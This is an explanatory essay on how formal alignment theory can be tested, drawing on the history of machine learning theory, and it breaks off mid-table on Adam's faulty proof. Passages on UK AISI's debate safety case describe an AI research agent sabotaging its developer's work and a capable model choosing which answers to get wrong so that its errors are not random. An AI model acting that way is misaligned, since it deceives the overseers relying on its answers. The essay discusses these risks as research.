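# Testing formal alignment theory against real AI systems, and the record of theory in machine learning

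## What formal alignment theory claims and what would count as a test

Formal alignment theory is the branch of AI alignment research that states its claims as definitions, theorems and algorithms with proofs. Alignment means making sure that AI systems do what humans want. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), used roughly these words in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving conceded that this definition leaves a good deal unspecified, including which humans and what "want" means.

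Some formal results are guarantees, for example that a certain training method produces honest answers given enough resources. Others are limits, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, lists the search for hard limits on safety among the main lines of current work. Many of these results concern systems that nobody has built, so it is hard to say what would confirm or refute them.

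### Machine learning in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. It turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by passing numbers through successive layers of simple operations. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs fall from the wanted ones on a set of examples. Training usually begins with random weights and lowers the loss by gradient descent. A computer repeatedly works out in which direction the loss rises fastest and moves all the weights a small step the opposite way. Each step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its direction of steepest rise and η for the step size. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, characterise such a system by four components: the network,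 the data, the objective and the update rule.

Training error is the network's error on the examples it trained on, and test error is its error on new examples from the same source. Users care about test error, or about the harder case of error on inputs from a different source, which a deployed system may encounter.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards for its actions rather than from a list of right answers. Training adjusts its policy (the rule that gives its action in each situation) to collect more reward. Designers can seldom express what they want as a number, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. For example, people's ratings of a chatbot's answers stand in for whether the answers are true and useful. Much of alignment theory is about what happens when the proxy differs from what the designers want.

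*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on alignment and training data, gives one reason not to rely only on testing the finished system. Two networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their answers in quite different ways, and then behave differently on new inputs. An engineer cannot tell from good scores alone which of the two she has. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of UK AISI's research agenda, similarly holds that high assurance will require formal guarantees as well as observation.

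### Three questions about any theorem

A result from school physics helps separate three questions that are easy to confuse. When a block slides from rest down a frictionless ramp of height h, its potential energy, mgh, all becomes kinetic energy, ½mv². It therefore reaches the bottom at speed v = √(2gh), regardless of its mass or the ramp's slope. For a height of one metre, this is about 4.4 metres per second.

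Is the proof right? Anyone can check the algebra, and no experiment with blocks has any bearing on it.

No real ramp strictly meets the condition, so it is more useful to ask how close one comes. Suppose the block and ramp are wooden, with a coefficient of friction of 0.3. On a slope of 30 degrees, the block reaches the bottom at about 3.1 metres per second, about 30 per cent slower than the theorem gives. On a slope of 15 degrees, it does not slide at all. The proof is valid in both cases, but it is useless for working out what the block does on the 15-degree slope.

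A theorem's conclusion may not bear on what somebody wants to know. If the ramp is in a warehouse and the worry is that a crate will injure a worker, the theorem leaves out two things that matter: the crate's mass and whether anyone is standing at the bottom.

The bridge assumption is the claim that a real AI system meets a theorem's conditions closely enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold. Physicists who model a ramp as frictionless have a formula for how the error grows with friction. A theorem about perfectly optimal agents seldom comes with a similar correction. Without one, nobody can say whether an agent slightly short of optimal will behave almost as the theorem describes or completely differently.

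A programme that UK AISI's alignment team set out in May 2025 shows all three questions at work in one proposal. The team wants "asymptotic guarantees": proofs that a process with enough human data, training time and network capacity will yield a system that meets a stated specification. Its leading example is debate, a training game in which the winning strategy is supposed to be giving correct answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets the argument out in full, concerns an AI research agent that might sabotage the work of the company using it; *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) names the assumptions as well as the benefits. A developer who relied on the method would have to defend four claims:

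- training has in fact taught the models to play the game well;
- the game rewards correct answers, if the models play it well enough;
- the models' behaviour stays similar once they are in use;
- being correct most of the time is enough for safety.

A proof can mainly help establish whether the game rewards correct answers, and even that requires premises about the human judges. It is a bridge assumption that the models learned to play well, and another that they will keep behaving as they did in training. The claim about being correct most of the time concerns relevance to safety, and UK AISI's team acknowledges a problem with it. Learning theory typically gives a success rate of 1 − ε, for some small ε, and treats the failures as random. A sufficiently advanced model might instead choose which answers to get wrong, so an error rate of one in ten thousand, which would be tolerable if the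 errors were random, could be disastrous.

A worst-case result holds for every instance that meets its conditions, while an average-case result holds for typical instances. Average-case results are often easier to prove and closer to what engineers see, but they offer less assurance about a system that might be looking for the exceptions.

### Four kinds of test

The most direct test checks a theory's conclusion by applying an alignment method to a real model and seeing whether the predicted behaviour appears. UK AISI's team describes one version, "sandwiching", in which a person working with a model tries to match the performance of someone with greater expertise, who can then judge the result. In another version, one group trains bad behaviour into a model using a technique it keeps secret, a second group applies the alignment method, and the researchers measure how much of the bad behaviour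 remains. Both give evidence about the models that researchers can experiment on now. The team warns that sandwiching may hide the failures that matter, because alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks that humans can easily check.

A second approach is to measure an assumption. Tilting the ramp until the block begins to slip, for example, gives the coefficient of friction without timing a descent. This approach is attractive when the conclusion concerns systems that do not exist, because researchers may be able to examine the assumption today. In an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau of UK AISI argued for breaking the safety argument into its assumptions and turning each into either a precise theoretical statement or a clean evaluation. Some debate results, for instance, may need judgements that remain stable when a question changes slightly,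 and UK AISI proposes in its agenda to test this by making small changes to questions put to both people and models. An assumption that fails in present systems is a serious problem for any claim about those systems, but one that holds today may still fail in a more capable model.

Researchers can also check a consequence in a toy model, a system small or simple enough to analyse completely. Physics teachers do this with an air track, on which a glider moves almost without friction. Irving's talk argues for such models, calling them "spherical cows" after the joke about the physicist who begins by assuming a spherical cow. They are deliberately wrong, isolating one feature so that researchers can prove things about it. Researchers then have to find out whether the insight holds in a large training run, a step people sometimes skip. A toy model can show that an effect is possible and that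 the mathematics describes it properly, but because the model was built to satisfy the theorem's conditions, its agreement with the theorem is no evidence that anything else satisfies them.

Finally, theorists can test a claim by looking for counterexamples on paper. Take the claim that a block released at height h on any frictionless track reaches the foot at speed √(2gh). If the track has a hump in the middle that is taller than the starting point, the block slides back and never reaches the foot, so the claim needs another condition. Alignment theorists can test claims this way before any relevant system exists. A single counterexample refutes a claim about every case, though a claim about typical cases may still hold. Failure to find a counterexample is much weaker evidence, and its weight depends on who looked and how hard.

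### Problems that have not yet appeared

*On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, the opening essay of Shimi's series *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment*, which he began in 2021, compares alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. There are no patients to examine and no way to try a drug. Scientists check their claims against observations, and engineers try a design, watch it fail and improve it, but neither method works until the problem exists. Shimi adds that an advanced AI system might be so dangerous that there is only one chance to get a solution right.

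Shimi believed that experiments still have some value but lose their usual privileged status, and that researchers should spell out how each argument is supposed to produce knowledge. One of his examples is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's level of competence does not fix its goals. Shimi compares it with the "barriers" of complexity theory, results showing that whole families of proof techniques cannot settle a famous open problem. On this reading, the thesis blocks arguments that infer good goals from competence alone. Because it is a result about reasoning, the way to attack it is to find an argument of that kind that works. Edge cases, such as goals too complicated for a simple system to hold, barely weaken it.

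However, problems related to those expected in future AI systems already exist in current ones. In *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022), Beren Millidge proposed deliberately inducing deception and similar faults in models too weak to be dangerous, and studying them there. He argues against relying on pure reasoning partly because each stage of an argument has vastly many possible next steps, and without observations to correct it, a small early error throws off everything that follows. He says fields without such observations tend to split into schools that argue for generations. *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* and Millidge's essay both accept that present models supply evidence, but they differ over how much that evidence can establish.

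This reflects a difference in where research begins. Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* (2022) contrasts an "Engineering" approach with a "Philosophy" approach. Engineers start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Philosophers start from the limit of very advanced systems and are open to thought experiments that no current model could act out. They may both worry about misaligned objectives, the engineer because of the Facebook recommender system and the philosopher because of conceptual arguments like Bostrom's. They differ more on unfamiliar inputs, where the engineer thinks of self-driving cars. The philosopher expects more data to solve that problem and worries instead about settings where humans could not supply data even in principle.

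Much formal alignment theory is closer to philosophy than to engineering, because it is far easier to prove things about an ideal reasoner, with perfect consistency or unlimited computation, than about a real network. Some who study ideal agents doubt that experiments on present models bear on their work at all. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay criticizing a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues roughly the opposite, that predictions about future AI are credible only if they follow from a theory supported by evidence. Steinhardt was initially closer to the engineers' view, but came to think that most machine learning researchers underrate thought experiments and that the philosophers underrate data.

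### Why machine learning theory is the natural comparison

Machine learning offers alignment theorists decades of experience with how much proofs can establish about the same kind of object. Its conditions for theory were nearly ideal. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, whereas a physicist's equations only model the material thing. Simon and colleagues make the same point about measurement, since an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value, but they say complexity is the obstacle.

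Even so, theory has played a modest part in the field's success. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory's future, but grant that engineers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice" of the field. Nguyen says that researchers usually start from a result they can reproduce and explore outwards from it, and seldom set out to confirm a prediction made in advance. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) adds that recent theoretical work frequently relies on stylised models and limiting cases far from the largest systems, which amounts to the bridge assumption.

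Practice has also come before theory outside computing. Millidge gives the example of the steam engine, which James Watt greatly improved in 1764, decades before Sadi Carnot began to explain why such engines work. He doubts that alignment researchers can wait that long for a theory.

Comparing formal alignment theory with theory in machine learning may mislead in either direction. Machine learning theorists could measure the systems they studied whenever they liked. If their theories still fell short, people who theorise about systems they do not yet have should be modest. But trial and error against a score overtook theory in machine learning, and that method needs a system to test and failures that people can survive. Where either is missing, the record of trial and error is a poor argument for giving up on proofs. The aims also differ. A practitioner whose theory gives a bad estimate of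 test error loses little because she can quickly measure the error herself, but no one can do the same for a failure that appears only in a system more capable than any yet built.

The evidence comes from eight cases where theory was tested against a real system, or where no such test took place. Two are from machine learning: the theory of why networks do well on new data, and theories of how networks train, including those about the widely used Adam optimizer and networks of infinite width. The other six are from alignment research: logical induction and the theory of ideal agents; theorems that optimal agents seek power; the over-optimization of a proxy reward; debate as a way of supervising stronger systems; predictions about what forms inside a trained network; and attempts to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights.

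## Generalization theory and the success of neural networks

A trained system generalizes if it does well on examples that were not in its training data. In the 1990s, a mathematical theory of generalization shaped what many machine learning researchers built and gave them a reason to prefer other methods to neural networks. Neural networks became the dominant method anyway. The theory was a poor guide because, for networks of realistic size, its theorems allowed almost any outcome. Nobody has found a mistake in the proofs, and the benchmark experiments that made the theory look bad met its conditions about as well as any experiment could.

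### Uniform convergence and VC dimension

Suppose we choose a classifier, such as a rule for telling cats from dogs, before testing it on n random photographs. Its error rate on them will probably be close to its true error rate, just as a long run of coin tosses will probably come up heads about half the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two rates differ by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 50,000 photographs and 95 per cent confidence, this bound is 0.6 percentage points.

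This argument fails for a trained classifier, because the computer chooses the classifier after seeing the photographs, based on how well it does on them. Somebody who tosses a million fair coins twenty times each has a better than even chance of finding one that lands heads every time. The remedy is to require that training error and true error be close simultaneously for every classifier the computer might have chosen, which theorists call uniform convergence. With N candidates, ln(2/δ) in the formula becomes ln(2N/δ), which grows slowly as N increases. Having a million candidates instead of one raises the possible difference on 50,000 photographs from 0.6 of a point to 1.3.

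A neural network's weights vary continuously, so N is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in the Soviet Union, avoided this problem by counting patterns of answers instead of classifiers. On k inputs, yes-or-no classifiers can produce at most 2^k different patterns. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers, named after them, is the largest k such that the class can produce all 2^k patterns on some set of k inputs.

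The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is roughly the largest number of examples that the class can memorize whatever their labels. For straight lines that divide a plane into a yes side and a no side, it is three. If three points form a triangle, a line can separate any one of them from the other two, or leave all three on one side, which covers all eight patterns of labels. Every arrangement of four points has some pattern that lines cannot produce. If the points are the corners of a square, for example, no line puts one diagonal pair on the yes side and the other pair on the no side.

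The classical theorem bounds the generalization gap, which is test error minus training error. For a class of VC dimension d and n training examples, with high probability the gap is at most of order √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor, for every classifier in the class. The theorem assumes only that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. It is a worst-case result because the bound holds for every such distribution.

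According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Vapnik and Chervonenkis codified this approach in the 1970s, while artificial intelligence researchers were turning to symbolic methods. Machine learning researchers didn't seriously adopt such tools until the 1980s.

### Support vector machines and two bets

Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, written after he moved to AT&T Bell Laboratories, turned the bound into a design rule. An engineer arranges the candidate classifiers in nested classes of growing capacity. A larger class allows a lower training error but a larger gap, so she picks the class with the smallest sum of the two. Vapnik reported that such principles improved predictions in zip code recognition.

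The support vector machine (SVM) came out of the same laboratory. In *Data Mining History*, Guyon (2016) dates its real invention to when her colleague Bernhard Boser decided to implement one of Vapnik's algorithms. An SVM separates two groups of points using the flat boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Training finds the weights w and offset b that minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training input xᵢ with label yᵢ = ±1, and the margin is then 1/‖w‖. The kernel trick replaces w·x with a measure of similarity between inputs, so that a boundary that is flat in a high-dimensional space can be curved in the original one.

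This design appealed to theorists for two reasons. Its training problem is convex, or bowl-shaped, so any local minimum that a computer finds is the lowest point overall. With neural networks, *Supervised Classification* (2017) points out, engineers usually give up expecting to find that point. The design also came with a guarantee that, for inputs of limited size, the gap is at most of order ‖w‖/√n, which does not depend on the number of dimensions. A wide margin means a small ‖w‖, so an SVM can work in a space with far more dimensions than it has examples and still have a useful bound. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) credits this period with making machine learning a rigorous discipline, but adds that performance often lagged behind that of humans.

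Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks for images at Bell Labs, had an office near Vapnik's and argued with him about neural networks. *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (Piatetsky, 2014) gives LeCun's account. Vapnik trusted his bounds and worried that neural networks had no comparable way of controlling capacity. LeCun replied that capacity control mattered less than being able to compute a very complicated function with limited computation. He thought it was hopeless or extremely inefficient to use a kernel machine on raw pixels to recognize an object despite changes of position, lighting and background. The bound doesn't address this problem, because a class of classifiers can have a small gap between training and test error and still contain no accurate classifier.

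In 1995 Vapnik and Larry Jackel, who headed the group, made two bets. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of backpropagation (the procedure for computing a network's gradients layer by layer), described them in a lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand, in terms of conditions and bounds, why big neural networks trained by backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they would not, though he would still win if he worked it out himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

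Jackel lost, because no such theory existed in 2000. Vapnik lost too, because several banks were still using LeCun's technology in 2014. At one point in the late 1990s, LeCun's networks had read between 10 and 20 per cent of all cheques in the United States. Hinton thinks theory was irrelevant to neural networks' earlier difficulties. He blames computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small, and badly chosen starting weights. LeCun is more critical of theory. He says excessive regard for it led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite plenty of evidence that they worked. The two accounts are compatible, because SVMs did have the better theory, and Hinton counts that among the reasons researchers gave for switching.

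The data and the computers eventually became available. Entrants in the 2012 ImageNet competition had about 1.28 million labelled photographs for training a program to recognize 1,000 categories. The winning entry, a convolutional network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, left the correct category out of its five best guesses for 16.4 per cent of the test photographs. The best competing entry, which relied on hand-designed image features, had an error rate of about 26 per cent. Vapnik remained unconvinced, and KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) describes him challenging the ad hoc character of deep learning.

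Theory produced one lasting practical success in this period. In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a method that does only slightly better than guessing could always be turned into a nearly perfect one. Robert Schapire proved that it could, and with Yoav Freund he developed a practical version, AdaBoost. It trains a sequence of crude rules, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong, and then takes a weighted vote. If every rule beats chance by at least γ on its own weighted examples, the training error after T rounds is at most exp(−2γ²T). With rules that are right 60 per cent of the time, 550 rounds bring this below 1 in 50,000, so no mistakes remain on a training set of that size. Unlike most theorems discussed here, this one rests on an assumption that an engineer can check, by measuring how well the latest rule did at each round.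 Boosted decision trees became a standard tool for data in tables. Of 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published in 2015, 17 used the boosting program XGBoost.

### Random labels

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. One network trained on it, a reduced version of Google's Inception design, has 1,649,402 weights. Theorists have shown that the VC dimension of networks of this type is at least of the order of the number of weights. Taking d as 1.65 million gives √(d/n) = √33, or about 5.7. A gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. The network's measured gap was about 0.14. It would take about 81 million training photographs to bring the formula down to that figure.

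A defender of the theory could still hope that training reaches only a much smaller class of networks than all those possible. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the label of every training photograph with one drawn at random, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "aeroplane", and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The networks could now lower the training error only by memorizing the labels. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with explicit regularization (measures that limit how closely a model fits its training data) switched off.

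| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

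Every network memorized all or nearly all of the random labels and did no better than chance on new photographs. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted photographs with scrambled pixels, and pure noise. On ImageNet, a full-sized Inception network trained on random labels in 1,000 categories, without any tuning for those labels, reached 95.2 per cent accuracy on the training set and 0.11 per cent on the test set.

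Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorizing needs far fewer weights than these networks have. A network with a single hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs, where d is the number of values in each input. The proof projects the inputs onto a line, which puts them in order, and gives each input one hidden unit that switches on just before it and stays on afterwards. The output weights can then be set one at a time in that order, each giving its unit's input the right label without changing the outputs for earlier inputs. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, cropped as in the experiment to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network had.

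The small Inception network had a gap of 0.14 on true labels and 0.90 on random ones. A quantity that was the same in both runs cannot explain the difference. This rules out VC dimension, which is a property of the whole class of networks. It also rules out Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best member of a class can match random ±1 labels on the given inputs, averaged over many draws of those labels. A class that fits random labels perfectly has the maximum Rademacher complexity, 1. Uniform stability measures how much the trained model could change if one training example were swapped for another. Zhang and colleagues exclude it too, because its definition takes the worst case over all labels.

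"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" makes a similar case against explicit regularization as an explanation for generalization. Switching off all explicit regularization lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three points. The drop was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy on the first guess fell from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing. With the usual regularizers on, the ImageNet network still memorized about 90 per cent of its random labels. One exception was a small AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels under weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

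The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the labels or on the particular weights that training found. A network that has learned real categories might have wider margins or smaller weights than one that has memorized noise, and a generalization bound could use that difference. Some specialists in the theory criticized the paper for this reason. They had long known that an SVM could have the capacity to memorize and still generalize, and they had margin bounds to explain it. Zhang and colleagues discuss such models too. In one of their examples, a kernel method that fitted the MNIST handwritten digits exactly had a test error of 1.2 per cent. When they preprocessed the images, the error halved to 0.6 per cent, but the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390. It should have fallen if smaller weights explained the better generalization.

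### Bounds that grow with more data

Theorists responded with bounds based on the trained weights. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky published one in 2017, and Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues published another soon after. In outline, each bound is the product of the largest factors by which the layers can stretch their inputs, multiplied by a measure of how far training moved the weights from their starting point, and divided by the margin and by √m, where m is the number of training examples.

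Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change as the training set size m grows. They trained networks five layers deep and 1,024 units wide on MNIST, updating the weights after each example, until the networks classified 99 per cent of the training data with a fixed margin. The test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, while the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error drops to a little over a third of what it was and the bounds become nearly five times as large. The bounds have √m in the denominator, but the stretching factors and the distance travelled grew faster. The exponents are specific to this set-up, since the bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples, but a bound that can rise while the error falls does not explain the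 error well.

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a cleverer bound of the same type could succeed. They constructed a problem in which a very simple classifier generalizes almost perfectly and uniform convergence provably fails:

1. Each input has two parts. The signal is a short vector that points one way for label y = +1 and the opposite way for y = −1. The noise consists of D random numbers, with D much larger than the number of training examples, m. The noise has nothing to do with the label, and its squared length is about 32.
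2. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent. Its signal weights now point the right way. Its noise weights are the sum of all the noise vectors in the training set, each multiplied by its label.
3. On a new input, the signal contributes exactly 4y to the output. The new noise is nearly at right angles to all the old noise, so it contributes almost nothing, and the classifier gets the sign right.
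4. On a training input, the signal again contributes 4y, and the input's own noise, which is stored in the weights, contributes about 32y. The output is about 36y, and the training error is zero.
5. Now flip the sign of the noise in every training input and leave the signals and labels alone. The output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every one of these inputs wrong.

The last step matters because noise with its sign flipped is just as probable as the original, so the flipped data set could equally well have been the training set. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction δ of possible data sets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every classifier. If it excludes at most a quarter, then for at least half of all data sets, neither the data set nor its flipped version is excluded. For these, the bound has to cover a classifier with a true error near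 0 and an error of 1 on the flipped version, so the bound cannot be much below 1.

The argument holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all of which have tiny test errors. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units trained to distinguish points on two nested spheres. They moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even though its error on new points kept falling with more training data. They conjecture that training finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but crinkled close to the training points. The crinkles would hardly affect the error on new data but would make the bound useless.

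Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem covers these constructions and has not been extended to a real image classifier. It concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far the true error can be above or below the training error, but an engineer would worry only if the true error were much higher. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that all the techniques in use are in effect two-sided, including those usually presented as one-sided. They also acknowledge that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with weight decay.

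### Bounds that do rule something out

Some bounds for neural networks, including some PAC-Bayes bounds, are well below 1. In PAC-Bayes, the theorist fixes a probability distribution P over possible weights before seeing any data. After training, she replaces the single trained network with a second distribution Q, such as the trained weights plus random noise. The average gap for networks drawn from Q is at most about √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/2n), where KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. If the network tolerates a lot of noise in its weights, Q can be broad and KL(Q‖P) can be small.

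In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy trained small networks on MNIST, then used gradient descent to find the random noise to add to the weights that gave the best bound. They could guarantee an error of no more than about 17 per cent, when the actual error was 2 or 3 per cent. This was a great improvement on bounds that ruled out no error rate, although it applied to the noisy network and not to the one that training had produced. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the weights on the noise inputs likewise gives a classifier with a good bound, but no bound of the usual kind carries over to the original classifier.

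Compression gives another way to bound the gap. If a trained network can be written in b bits, using a code fixed beforehand, it is one of at most 2^b candidates. The formula for N candidates then bounds the gap by about √(b ln 2/2n). The small Inception network, stored in the ordinary way with 32 bits per weight, takes 53 million bits. For n = 50,000 this gives a bound of 19, which is worse than the one from VC dimension. To guarantee a gap below 0.5, the network would have to be compressed to about 36,000 bits, or one bit for every 46 weights.

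This kind of bound passes the test that Zhang and colleagues set. Memorizing 50,000 random labels in ten categories takes at least 166,000 bits, the amount of information in the labels, so the bound is at least 1.07. That is vacuous, as it should be when the real gap is 0.90. A network that has learned real categories may compress much further, which would lower the bound, but researchers have to check this for each network.

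Sanae Lotfi, Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues have extended this approach to large language models. In 2024 they published the first non-vacuous bounds for such models, meaning bounds that guarantee better performance than random guessing over the whole vocabulary. This is a weak standard for a system that writes fluent prose. The models were the size of the smaller versions of GPT-2, and they found that larger models compressed better and had better bounds. A second paper that year treated individual tokens (words or pieces of words) as the data points, instead of whole documents, and reached models as large as the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The guarantees in both papers cover the prediction of text from the same source as the training data, not whether a chatbot's answers are true.

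In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson argues that several supposed puzzles of deep learning also occur in simple models, such as high-degree polynomials with a mild penalty on the higher terms. These puzzles include good performance by models that have more weights than data points and by models that have fitted noise. He attributes them to the combination of a flexible model class and a soft preference for simple models within it. He argues that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds can describe this combination because they depend on the solution found rather than the size of the class. He grants that deep learning is distinctive in other ways, including its ability to learn useful representations of the data.

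Wilson is right that the random-label experiments refute only one way of measuring complexity, but his bounds may not explain why training finds compressible networks. An engineer also can't compute such a bound until she has trained the network, and by then she can estimate its error much more accurately by testing it on photographs she kept out of training. With 10,000 of these, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error within 1.4 percentage points of the measured error, with 95% confidence.

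A fairer test of an explanation is how well it predicts which of several networks will generalize best. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Yiding Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested over 40 measures this way on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. Measures related to PAC-Bayes, which depend on how much the weights can be changed before performance suffers, did best. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some tended to rank the networks in the wrong order. Michael Gastpar and colleagues later proved that when a network has many more weights than training examples, no bound computed only from the training data and the trained network can be tight for every source of data.

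### Hoogland's diagnosis

In *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, the alignment researcher Jesse Hoogland argues that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives. The evidence supports some of these criticisms much better than others.

The strongest criticism concerns metrics. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot distinguish a network that has learned from one that has memorized, and later measures based on the weights can grow while the error shrinks. Hoogland also thinks theorists overstate the value of PAC-Bayes, compression and margins, because robustness to noise is an imperfect proxy for generalization. The record is more mixed on this point, since these methods gave the only bounds below 1 and related measures did best in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues.

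He criticizes empirical risk minimization, the framework in which a learner picks whatever has the lowest training error. Zhang and colleagues' results support his criticism, since a network with zero training error may generalize well or not at all, and the framework gives no way of choosing between the two. The bridge assumption that training and test data come from the same source, which most people would suspect first, holds almost exactly on a benchmark such as CIFAR-10. The bound was still too weak to be of use there.

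Classical results are most informative when there are far more examples than the model class has dimensions. The small Inception network had 33 weights for every photograph, so these results seem to address the wrong case. Language models have partly reversed the ratio. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, nearly 30 for every weight. The old theorem still does not apply as it stands, because it assumes independent examples and successive words of a text are far from independent. But the objection that there are too few examples per weight is weaker for language models than it was for image classifiers.

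The theory's objectives are harder to judge. Hoogland thinks that bounds mainly give theorists something to compete over, and that theorists should try to explain what experimenters observe. Simon and colleagues likewise ask for quantitative predictions in their case for a scientific theory of deep learning. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* goes further and compares deep learning to teaching a student a skill rather than to fitting a curve to data. If that comparison is right, bounding the error on more data of the same kind is too narrow a goal. On the other hand, boosting began with a question about guarantees and became an everyday tool.

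Hoogland's hopes rest on singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of the loss, and on closer attention to observed phenomena such as double descent. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) disputes the value of studying such phenomena as separate puzzles. It finds little evidence that many of the best-known ones, including double descent, occur in real applications.

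## Theories of how networks train: the Adam optimizer, step sizes and infinite width

Before a network can do well on new photographs, training has to reduce its error on the photographs it learns from. Whether it does depends on hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose in advance, such as the size of each step and the width of each layer. Theorists have studied these choices for decades, with uneven results. The convergence proof published with Adam, the most widely used training algorithm, was wrong, and engineers kept using the algorithm anyway. The classical condition on step size is correct, but networks train well with step sizes that violate it. The theory of infinitely wide networks at first described networks that learn no features of their data, and later produced rules for setting up large models.

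### Adam's faulty proof

Plain gradient descent uses one step size for every weight. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, in effect gives each weight its own. For every weight it keeps a running average m of the gradients g and a running average v of their squares:

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes the weight by −αm/√v, where α is the step size. A tiny constant added to √v prevents division by zero. The settings β₁ and β₂, both between 0 and 1, determine how quickly older gradients fade from the averages. At the usual β₂ of 0.999, v reflects roughly the last thousand gradients, while at 0.1 it reflects little more than the latest one. Dividing by √v makes a weight whose gradients are always tiny move about as far as one whose gradients are always large.

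Kingma and Ba analysed Adam in a repeated game. In each round, the algorithm picks a point, then receives that round's loss function and incurs the loss at that point. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the single point that was best in hindsight. Kingma and Ba claimed that for convex loss functions, regret grows no faster than √T. The average regret per round would then shrink towards zero, so Adam would eventually do as well on average as the best fixed point.

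Reddi, Kale and Kumar refuted this in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019), which won a best paper award when they first presented it in 2018. Their counterexample has one weight, x, confined between −1 and 1. The loss cycles through Cx, −x and −x, where C is greater than 2. If C is 3, the three losses add up to x, so the best constant value of x is −1. For this case their recipe sets β₂ to 0.1 and β₁ to zero, which means no averaging of gradients. The step size can stay fixed. The table shows what Adam does once v has settled into a repeating pattern.

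| Round | Gradient | v | √v | Change in x, in step sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.21 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.72 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.07 | 1.04 | +0.97 |

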